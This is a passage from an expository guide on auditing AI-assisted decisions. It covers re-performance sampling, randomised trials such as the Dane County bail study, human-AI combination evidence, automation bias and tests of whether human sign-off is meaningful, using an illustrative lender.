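In re-performance, qualified people decide a sample of cases again and the auditor compares their answers with the original decisions. A good example is *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme that mainly serves older people. The government pays the insurers a fixed amount per patient, so they may profit from refusing care. The insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get approval for a treatment in advance.

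The inspector general's staff obtained lists of every denial that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. They drew 250 prior-authorisation denials at random and dropped three ineligible ones. Specialists in medical coding and billing then checked each request against the Medicare rules that the insurer had cited. If the answer depended on medical need, a physician read the records. The denial stood if that physician thought the treatment unnecessary. Otherwise, a panel of three physicians had to agree that it was necessary, and a coding specialist then checked the coverage rules. Finding an error took more people than clearing the insurer, so the method probably favoured the insurers.

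An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In one case, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such restriction, and the physicians concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

This kind of audit works whether or not software influenced the decisions. In a parallel sample of refused payments, 18% met the rules, and the causes included programming errors in systems and staff overlooking documents. One insurer's system chose the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider. The claim was for only $108, but the insurer reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

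The 13% is the share of denials that original Medicare would probably have approved. The share that broke the rules could be lower, because many insurers had applied clinical criteria of their own, such as requiring an x-ray before a CT scan. The agency that runs Medicare lets insurers add criteria that do not contradict its rules, but its guidance was too vague for the inspector general to tell whether some of the denials were allowed.

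AHIP, the insurers' trade group, called the report misleading and pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). If 5% of requests are denied and 13% of denials are mistaken, about 0.7% of all requests, or one in 150, meet the rules and are still refused. AHIP's point is fair for the programme as a whole, but it doesn't change the error rate among denials. The sample also contained no approvals, so it can't show how many approvals were wrong.

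Appeals would have been a poor substitute for the sample. Within three months, the insurers had reversed only about a fifth of their denials of requests that met the coverage rules, mostly after an appeal.

### How much a sample can show

The physicians and coding specialists disagreed with 33 of the 247 denials, or 13.4%. For a simple random sample, the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another, is:

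√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.134 × 0.866/247) ≈ 0.022

Taking 1.96 standard errors on each side gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 18%. The HHS Office of Inspector General published a slightly wider interval, 8.9% to 19.3%, partly because it sampled the insurers unevenly to limit the largest ones' paperwork. Each sampled denial represented about 104 others at the two insurers with the most denials, but only about 21 at the nine with the fewest. A mistake at one of those two insurers therefore moved the estimate about five times as much as a mistake at one of the nine. For all 12,273 eligible denials that week, the published interval amounts to between about 1,100 and 2,400 mistaken denials.

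Even a sample without errors leaves some doubt. Suppose an auditor re-performs 300 of the lender's refusals and agrees with all of them. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct files would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore rule out error rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year, as many as 1,000 refusals could still be wrong. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 files without an error.

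The sample is much less informative about small groups. If 4% of the refused applicants receive fortnightly pay, the 300 files will include only about 12 of them. Even if all 12 were correct, the auditor could rule out only error rates above about 22% for that group. An auditor who suspects a problem with fortnightly payslips should draw a separate sample of those applicants.

### AI systems as graders

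Re-performance takes a lot of work, so it would help if AI systems could do some of the grading. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RSI-Prime* on AI agents that train other models. They collected complete logs of 350 training experiments, and a language model extracted 90,738 records of decisions, such as which data to use. A model then graded each decision three times, and the grade was set by majority vote. The criteria were whether the analysis supported the choice, whether the choice suited the goals and constraints at the time, and whether the agent carried it out properly. This is a process standard, since a successful experiment did not guarantee a good grade. About 92% of the records counted as high quality.

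Two people then independently checked 400 randomly chosen records, with a third to settle disagreements, and accepted 97.5% of the quality grades. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the checkers could see the model's grade and reasons, and accepting a plausible grade is easier than coming up with one independently. Bad decisions were also rare, so only about 30 of the 400 records would have had a bad grade. If the ten rejected grades were all for bad decisions that the model had graded as good, the model would have missed about a quarter of the bad decisions in the sample.

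There is better evidence that the grades are useful. When the researchers trained an agent only on the decisions that passed, it scored 48.2 on a benchmark of model training, compared with 45.6 when they trained it on all of them. But these agents left a detailed log of their reasoning and actions, while an underwriter who signs a draft may leave only a signature.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their human check to estimate how many decisions the model overlooked, because they sampled from the records it had already extracted. Human auditors face the same problem. The Medicare sample came from lists that the insurers supplied, so a denial missing from a list could not be selected. At the lender, the document model might reject a blurred payslip and the applicant might give up, and no refusal would be recorded. To find such cases, the auditor has to start from another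 source, such as the log of applications received, and check that each one led to a decision.

### Tolerances on several measures

No single standard is enough, so an auditor will usually need several. COSO makes a related suggestion about future controls over generative AI. Because these systems are probabilistic, it expects organisations to rely increasingly on acceptable ranges for several measures instead of a single pass or fail, though it does not require this. Its examples include accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, cybersecurity and how fast the model changes.

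Its examples mostly describe the AI system, but the same approach could work for decisions. The lender might set tolerances like these, with invented figures:

| Standard | Measure | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Refusals that contradict the credit policy | Below 2%, with 95% confidence |
| Process | Files with a misread fact, whether or not it changed the decision | At most 3% |
| Experts | Refusals that an outside panel would have approved | At most 5% |
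| Consistency | Pairs of underwriters who disagree on the same file | At most 10% |
| Outcome | Defaults among approved loans | Between 4% and 6% |

The default rate has a lower limit because very few defaults could mean that the lender is turning away people who would have repaid. The confidence level affects how many files the auditor must check. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 2% of refusals contradict the policy, the auditor would need about 150 files with no errors, or nearly 240 with one.

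The lender should fix the tolerances before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it could choose ones it meets. It also shouldn't average the measures into one score, because a low default rate doesn't help an applicant whose payslip it misread.

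## How can an auditor tell whether AI made the decisions better?

A lender could meet every tolerance it set for its decisions and still have been better off without its agent. To tell whether the AI helped, an auditor has to compare three arrangements on similar applications: underwriters deciding alone, underwriters deciding with the agent's draft, and the agent deciding alone. Comparing underwriters with and without the draft shows whether the agent improves their decisions, and comparing underwriters who have the draft with the agent alone shows whether they improve on its decisions.

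Few organisations have tried all three arrangements, and those that have may learn little from comparing them. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender that relied on loan officers until 2020, on an AI model alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then on officers who see the model's recommendation. Comparing profits across these periods would not show which arrangement worked best, because business conditions changed too. The lender brought officers back because a cap on interest rates had led the model to refuse too many applicants.

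### Selective labels

Suppose the lender's underwriters used to approve 700 of every 1,000 applications, and 70 of those loans defaulted. With the agent, they approve 680, and 48 default. The default rate has fallen from 10% to about 7%, but that doesn't show the decisions are better overall, because the lender may also be refusing more people who would have repaid. It can't check, because it has no way to observe whether the people it refused would have repaid.

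A decision determines which outcomes anyone can later observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge keeps a person in jail until trial, that person has no chance to skip court or commit a crime in the community, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary.

Testing the agent on past loans doesn't solve the problem, because underwriters may have acted on something the records leave out, such as a convincing explanation for a missed payment. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range for how an algorithm would have compared with the underwriters. Getting a single figure requires assuming that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details would have repaid equally often.

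### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids much of the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Soon after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to require a cash deposit as bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and eight facts about criminal history, rates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation of release or cash bail.

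For each case, the researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the recommendation. They computed the recommendation for every case, so they could also compare it with decisions the judge made without seeing it.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Score recommended cash bail, judge chose release | 195 | 162 |
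| Score recommended release, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

When the judge saw the score, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the judge did pay some attention to it. But the share of wrong decisions did not change detectably, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. An auditor would have been wrong to take the rise in agreement as a sign of better decisions.

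The score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher when the researchers counted violent crimes. Their introduction reports the same for missed court dates, but the detailed results support it only for violent crime. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts about each person. Language models have improved enormously since then, so that result is out of date.

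The analysis covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each arm, they could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points.

### Why randomising works

The researchers could compare error rates even though they never saw how people with cash bail would have behaved if released without it. The method takes only a little algebra, shown here with the lender's figures. Suppose the lender decides at random which applications come with the agent's draft.

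A lender can make two kinds of mistake, approving someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid. In each arm of the trial, let B be the share of all applicants who got a loan and defaulted, R the share who got one and repaid, and F the share whom the lender refused although they would have repaid. The lender can measure B and R but not F.

Let g be the share of all applicants who would repay if they got a loan. Each of them was either approved or refused, so g = R + F, and therefore F = g − R. The error rate is then:

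E = B + F = B + g − R

The lender doesn't know g. But because it assigned the applications at random, g is the same in both arms, apart from chance. It cancels when the auditor subtracts the error rate without the agent (E₀) from the error rate with it (E₁):

E₁ − E₀ = (B₁ − B₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

The lender's records contain every quantity on the right-hand side. With the agent, 48 applicants in 1,000 defaulted and 632 repaid. Without it, 70 defaulted and 630 repaid. The difference in wrong decisions is (48 − 70) − (632 − 630) = −24, so the agent prevented 24 wrong decisions per 1,000 applications, lowering the error rate by 2.4 percentage points.

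The error rates are still unknown. These figures only narrow g to between 63.2% and 93%, so the underwriters alone got between 7% and 37% of applications wrong. The auditor can say that the agent improved the decisions, but not that the decisions are good.

This calculation counts both kinds of error equally, but a lender might not. If a default costs the lender $8,000 and a wrongful refusal costs it $500 in lost profit, a wrongful refusal gets 1/16 the weight of a default. The formula still works if R₁ − R₀ is multiplied by that weight. The agent then saves 22 × $8,000 + 2 × $500 = $177,000 per 1,000 applications. Applicants would weigh the errors differently. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights for unnecessary cash bail from a hundredth to a hundred times that of a mistaken release, and the score alone was not clearly better than the judge at any of them.

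### Assumptions and bounds

The argument assumes that assignment is truly random, that every case has some chance of being assigned to either arm, and that the AI affects the outcome only through the decision. The last assumption would fail in Dane County if the judge told people about their scores and that changed how they behaved. It would fail at the lender if the agent also changed the interest rate, because a costlier loan is harder to repay.

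The judge's decision in one case also must not depend on whether earlier cases came with a score. This may be the hardest assumption to defend, because people get used to their tools. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials had dealt with this problem. An underwriter might rely on the agent more each month, start ignoring it after too many poor drafts, or gradually learn when to trust it. If the lender randomises file by file, the files without a draft go to underwriters who are used to having one and may have lost some of their own skill.

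Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising underwriters instead. Some would always have the agent, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop using it at different times. Comparing new users with long-time users would show how habits form, and comparing underwriters who have just lost the agent with those who never had it would show whether skills fade. But a small lender may not have enough underwriters for reliable comparisons.

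Even a perfect trial of this kind can only give a range for how well AI would decide alone, unless the AI decides some of the cases itself. Among the 943 people in Dane County whose judge did not see the score, the judge and the score disagreed about 284. The judge released 195 of these against the score's recommendation, so the researchers could observe how they behaved. The judge required cash bail for the other 89, whom the score recommended releasing, so how they would have behaved under that recommendation is unknown. Following the score for those 89 could have meant anything from 89 fewer errors, if all of them would have behaved well, to 89 more, if none would have.

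Bounds can still give a clear answer. About 5% of everyone in the study was involved in a new violent crime. If the rate was 10% among the 195, requiring cash bail from all of them would have prevented about 20 errors and created about 175, a net increase of 155. Even if the score was right about all 89 of the others, it would still have made 66 more errors than the judge. For new crimes of any kind, which involved 25% of people, the same rough calculation shows the score making only about eight more errors than the judge in the best case, a difference too small to be sure of.

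An auditor also has to decide what counts as an error. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat cash bail as correct if the person would have misbehaved after an unconditional release. But some people would miss court whether or not they paid a deposit, and cash bail counts as correct for them even though it doesn't get them to court.

### Evidence without a trial

Many organisations already assign cases to people more or less at random, and some of those people are stricter than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how researchers have used this variation to compare algorithms with bail judges. Suppose a lenient underwriter approves 800 of 1,000 files, and a strict one approves 600 of another 1,000, of which 45 default. The auditor can have the agent exclude the 200 loans it rates riskiest from the lenient underwriter's 800. If 30 of the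 remaining 600 defaulted, the agent would have chosen better than the strict underwriter at the same approval rate, although the lenient underwriter had already screened out 200 files.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used a more elaborate version to study overrides by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, whatever the judge's skill. They extrapolated from the results of other judges, including more lenient ones, to estimate how the people a judge had detained would have behaved if released.

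On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for similar defendants, so an auditor could not have picked them out by their override rates. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance than the other judges to mental health, substance abuse and money, and far less to demographic factors such as race.

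These results depend on the extrapolation being accurate and on judges caring only about misconduct, as that city's law required. They also seem to contradict the Dane County trial, in which the judge did better than the score. This may be partly because the Dane County formula recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge required it from only 25%. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at equal release rates, so a harsh cut-off could not count against the algorithm.

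Override analysis is harder when the AI recommends more than yes or no. At the Chinese lender, Chen and colleagues estimated the profit each approved loan would have made on the terms the model proposed. On average, the loan officers' changes lowered profit by about 0.5% of the money lent, but they raised it in 52% of cases. The model had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, so its profit on them is hypothetical. The data also leave out applicants whom officers refused against the model's advice.

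An auditor can also compare cases just above and just below a cut-off. According to *Algorithmic Help*, in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023), judges in Kentucky already saw risk scores, and from June 2011 they also received recommendations, but only when the score was below a cut-off. People close to the cut-off on either side should be nearly alike, so a jump in decisions there probably comes from the recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This shows that the recommendations changed decisions, but not whether the decisions were better.

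The comparison is unreliable if people can choose their side of the cut-off. One large American car lender had stricter rules for loans above 125% of the car's value. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied its underwriting in *Rise of the Machines* (2025), and their earlier slides show that human underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that cut-off. An auditor who compared loans on either side would have mistaken this for an effect of the rules.

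An organisation that introduces an AI system branch by branch can compare the branches that have it with those that don't have it yet. This works best if the order is random. If the keenest or busiest branches get the system first, they may differ from the others in ways that affect their loans.

### Do people and AI do better together?

An auditor with no local evidence can look at experiments done elsewhere. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

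How much people and AI gained from working together depended a lot on which was better alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, an AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

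Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read new studies. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). On decision tasks, AI alone now clearly did better than people alone, whereas in Dane County Llama 3 did worse.

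The comparison with the better of the two uses only 171 results, because few researchers tested AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work. Still, the same pattern appeared in two almost separate sets of studies, which is fairly strong evidence that adding a reviewer to a good AI system often makes its decisions worse.

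Results from lending experiments are more mixed. The car lender randomly assigned about two million applications to either a machine or a human underwriter, which led to about 140,000 loans. Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's loans were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default and made 10.2% more profit. The machine also charged higher interest, so its advantage did not come only from choosing borrowers.

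People improved decisions in other lending experiments. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a field experiment on loan evaluation, found that people and an algorithm together did better than either alone. Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that the gains came from a few well-chosen overrides and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in risky approvals. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, an experiment at an Asian microloan company, people reduced defaults below the machine's level when they had both extensive information and explanations of its recommendations.

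People and AI can also do well together when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. But that study combined the diagnoses of people and machines, whereas the lender's underwriter sees the agent's answer before deciding and may repeat its mistakes.

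### What the lender's auditor could run

The easiest test is to examine the overrides. When the underwriter signs the agent's draft unchanged, the decision is the same as the agent's alone, so only overrides can make a difference. In the earlier example, the underwriter overrode 80 drafts in 1,000 applications, fixing 30 and spoiling 50. An outside panel could decide those 80 files again without seeing the draft or the final decision. If overrides were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur only about 3% of the time. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the underwriter was making the agent's decisions worse.

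The auditor would need about 125 overrides, from about 1,600 applications, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true split of that size. The panel's verdicts also cover refused applicants, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for repayments. However, the verdicts measure agreement with experts, and the test can't show how underwriters would do without the agent.

For that, the lender could hide the agent's draft on a random half of the files while still recording it. After a year or so, the auditor gives each file a score of 1 if the borrower defaulted, −1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the lender refused the loan. The difference between the two average scores is the difference in error rates derived above. The number of files needed in each arm is about:

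n = 7.84 × (s₀² + s₁²) / d²

d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and s₀² and s₁² are the variances of the scores in the two arms. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d at the usual 5% significance level. With the lender's figures, the variances are about 0.39 and 0.34.

| Change in the share of wrong decisions | Files needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 10 points | About 570 |
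| 5 points | About 2,300 |
| 2.4 points | About 9,900 |
| 1 point | About 57,000 |

A lender with 1,000 applications a month would need 20 months to collect enough files to detect the 2.4-point improvement, and another year to see who repaid. If it gave wrongful refusals a weight of only 1/16, about 2,000 files in each arm would be enough, because the test would then mostly measure defaults. The lender would learn about its losses sooner, but would learn little about whether it was turning away good applicants.

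An auditor can also save time by having a panel judge the files. The panel would need to judge about 880 files in each arm to detect a fall in wrong decisions from 12% to 8%, which is a lot of work but requires no waiting.

The lender could also approve some refused applicants at random and see who repays. One lender did this while testing its product. It approved 60–65% of the applications its algorithm would have rejected, according to an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments. If about 30% of refused applicants would default, the lender in the example would need about 320 such loans to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. If each loan were $8,000, it should expect to lose more than $650,000, and some borrowers would have debts they couldn't pay. Smaller loans would cost less, but people may be more likely to repay them.

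Any of these tests could miss the misread payslip. If the document model supplies the income figure in both arms of a trial, applicants paid every two weeks will face the same wrongful refusals with or without the agent's draft, so comparing the arms won't reveal the errors. A panel that works from the extracted figure instead of the payslip will repeat the mistake. To test the document model, the lender would need people to read the payslips in one arm, and enough applicants paid every two weeks in both arms to show a difference.

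## Does the person who signs off really decide?

An underwriter signs every refusal at the lender. The signature shows that the underwriter could have stopped the refusal, but not that anyone opened the payslip. Financial auditors know this problem well because managers often sign off reports that someone else prepared. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors in the United States, warns in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Auditors should find out how the reviewer looked for discrepancies, what the reviewer concluded and whether anyone corrected the errors. If the reviewer worked from a computer-generated report, auditors should also test whether the report was complete and accurate.

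### Cigna's claim reviews

In 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, a large American health insurer. The software checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of diagnoses that justify the billed treatment. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor signs a denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

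Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments. In a longer statement, it said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after patients have received care, and pays 94% of claims automatically. Doctors can also resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them.

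A federal judge let part of a proposed class action against Cigna proceed in March 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that month, they proposed a schedule for arguing whether the case can be a class action, which would run until March 2027.

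An auditor would learn more from PxDx's list of approved diagnoses than from the doctors' signatures, whether or not PxDx counts as AI. In 2014, Cigna added a nerve test to the list after officials estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, ProPublica reported. If the doctors did only what the former employees described, the people who approved that change decided those claims.

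### Automation bias

Reviewers may defer to software even when they have plenty of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. An underwriter makes an error of commission by signing a mistaken "decline", and an error of omission by missing a forged payslip because the agent raised no concern.

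Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In an older experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 30% of the rest. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real products may err much less often, so these figures don't show how many mistakes would happen in a clinic.

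In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people a task much like checking the lender's document model. Each person looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted was correct. The researchers had actually written these figures. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules about which emissions count.

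The misread payslip resembles that last group. The payslip does show $2,000, so the underwriter has to check the pay period to see the mistake. Beck and colleagues used few tables and recruited online workers, so an experienced underwriter might do better. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that a stronger incentive is enough, since a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures.

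### Following some advice and rejecting the rest

Reviewers can also fail without deferring much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In the study, 528 people did sums against the clock and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

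Some professionals chose alone. Others had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, or from a "fair" AI that ignored both, and the researchers told them which kind they had. Those with advice were equally likely to follow either kind. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The fair AI eliminated the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality.

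Yet the professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. The professionals rejected a lot of advice but did not filter out the discriminatory part. The payments may have contributed to this, because they rewarded participants for choosing good performers but not for treating applicants fairly. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

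The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Time, override rates and written reasons

The lender's software probably records how long each file stays open. If a file was open for only one second, nobody read it properly, but a longer time doesn't prove that someone did. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. Those who took longer over the whole task were somewhat more accurate, but only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between them. The log can also make a careful underwriter look careless, for example if they read ten files and then sign them all together.

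A record of which documents the underwriter opened would be more useful. In a simulated review task in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers let through 16 wrong figures, all in reviews where they never looked up a line exposing the error. In the 20 reviews where they did look up such a line, they always corrected the figure. People may behave differently from the simulated reviewers, but an underwriter who never opens the payslip can't notice the pay period.

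An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides fixed errors or caused them, as with the lender's 8%, or even whether the underwriter reads the files. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that the underwriter rejects, and f the share of correct drafts that the underwriter rejects:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong. An underwriter who rejects 81% of the wrong drafts and 1% of the correct ones has the same 5% override rate as one who rejects 5% of all drafts at random. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, since it could mean the agent has changed or the underwriter has stopped reading.

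Written reasons for overrides can help to tell these two underwriters apart. "The payslip is fortnightly" is a claim an auditor can check, while "poor overall profile" could cover a hunch or a prejudice. But a lender that asks for reasons only when underwriters override will have none for the wrong drafts they accepted, and the extra work may discourage overrides. When Beck and colleagues required people to supply the right figure for each one they rejected, people rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, and overall accuracy did not suffer. The lender could instead ask for a short reason on a random sample of all files, so that accepting a draft doesn't become easier than overriding it.

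### Deciding again without the draft

To measure the draft's influence, the auditor can have other underwriters from the same team decide a sample of the files again, without seeing the agent's draft or the original decision. Some of the new decisions will differ from the originals simply because underwriters disagree. But if the draft had no influence, files where only the original decision matches the draft should be about as common as files where only the new decision does.

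Suppose the two decisions differ on 24 of 200 files, and the original agrees with the draft on 20 of those 24. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the draft almost certainly affected the decisions. To find out whether it improved them, the auditor needs an outside panel or another standard for judging the 24 files.

Like an outside panel, the second underwriter needs the payslip itself, not just the extracted income figure. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, so the test may make underwriters more careful than usual. The lender could make deciding first a routine step for difficult files.

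### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to put files with known errors into the underwriter's queue and count how many the underwriter catches. The lender has to intercept these files before any letter goes out, and should use invented applicants or copies of closed cases.

Suppose an underwriter catches 12 of 40 planted errors. That is a catch rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 47%. If 100 of the agent's 1,000 drafts are wrong, the underwriter would let about 70 of them through, but the true number could be anywhere from 53 to 83. A colleague who caught 18 of 40 might not be any better, because a gap that size could easily be luck. Estimating a catch rate near 30% to within five percentage points would take about 320 planted errors, so the lender would probably have to pool results across its team.

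The catch rate alone doesn't show whether an underwriter can tell good files from bad, because one who rejected 30% of all files at random would also catch about 30% of the errors. The auditor should therefore include files known to be correct and count the false alarms, meaning the correct files that the underwriter rejects. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers, acknowledges that it didn't measure false alarms.

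Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers that an AI had drawn from databases. The checks stopped between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on the type, but only 44% of the AI's own wrong answers. They also stopped more than a third of the unaltered correct answers. No people took part, but a human reviewer's score could be misleading for the same reason. A reviewer with the catch rates from the emissions experiment would score 82% on a test of mistyped digits and 31% on a test of misapplied rules.

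The auditor can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors that earlier re-performance found, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. The number of planted errors also matters. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which *Counting the Bandages* mentions as a limit on its own results. If the agent is usually wrong in 1% of files and the auditor plants errors in another 10%, underwriters may become more alert and catch a larger share of errors than they normally do.

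### COSO's line between reliance and non-reliance

How much evidence an auditor needs about the AI depends partly on what the reviewer does with its output. COSO says that reliance occurs when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. The definition is for controls over financial reporting, and COSO's example is an AI system that matches accounting entries to supporting documents. The same line can be drawn at the lender:

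| | Reliance | Non-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| COSO's example | A manager approves the entries using only the AI's output | The person responsible redoes the match for all or a sample of entries and documents the review |
| At the lender | The underwriter signs after reading the agent's draft | The underwriter opens the payslip and works out the debt ratio again |
| Evidence | The prompt, configuration and model version; the reasons for the sampling; how staff resolved exceptions; enough records to show that the control was well designed and worked | A record of the repeated work and the approval, with less evidence about the AI |

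The lender might prefer to call its underwriters' work non-reliance, because it would then need less evidence about the AI. An auditor should not accept that description based on a signature alone. The rule about samples is also rather lenient. If underwriters redo one file in ten, the other nine applicants still depend on the agent's work alone. It would be safer to ask for the evidence required for reliance in those nine cases.

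### Is human oversight worth requiring?

Many rules for AI require human oversight, and under some laws it matters whether a person's involvement was meaningful. The technology policy scholar Ben Green argues that such requirements can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that could not defend letting an inaccurate system decide alone may find it easier to adopt it if a person signs off on the results. If that person catches few errors, the decisions will be much the same as the system's own, but the public will be more reassured and the person who signed may be blamed.

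Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW on the EU's proposed AI Act, recommended testing whether oversight works. Walter wrote that nobody should rely on oversight that fails to prevent harm or makes it worse.

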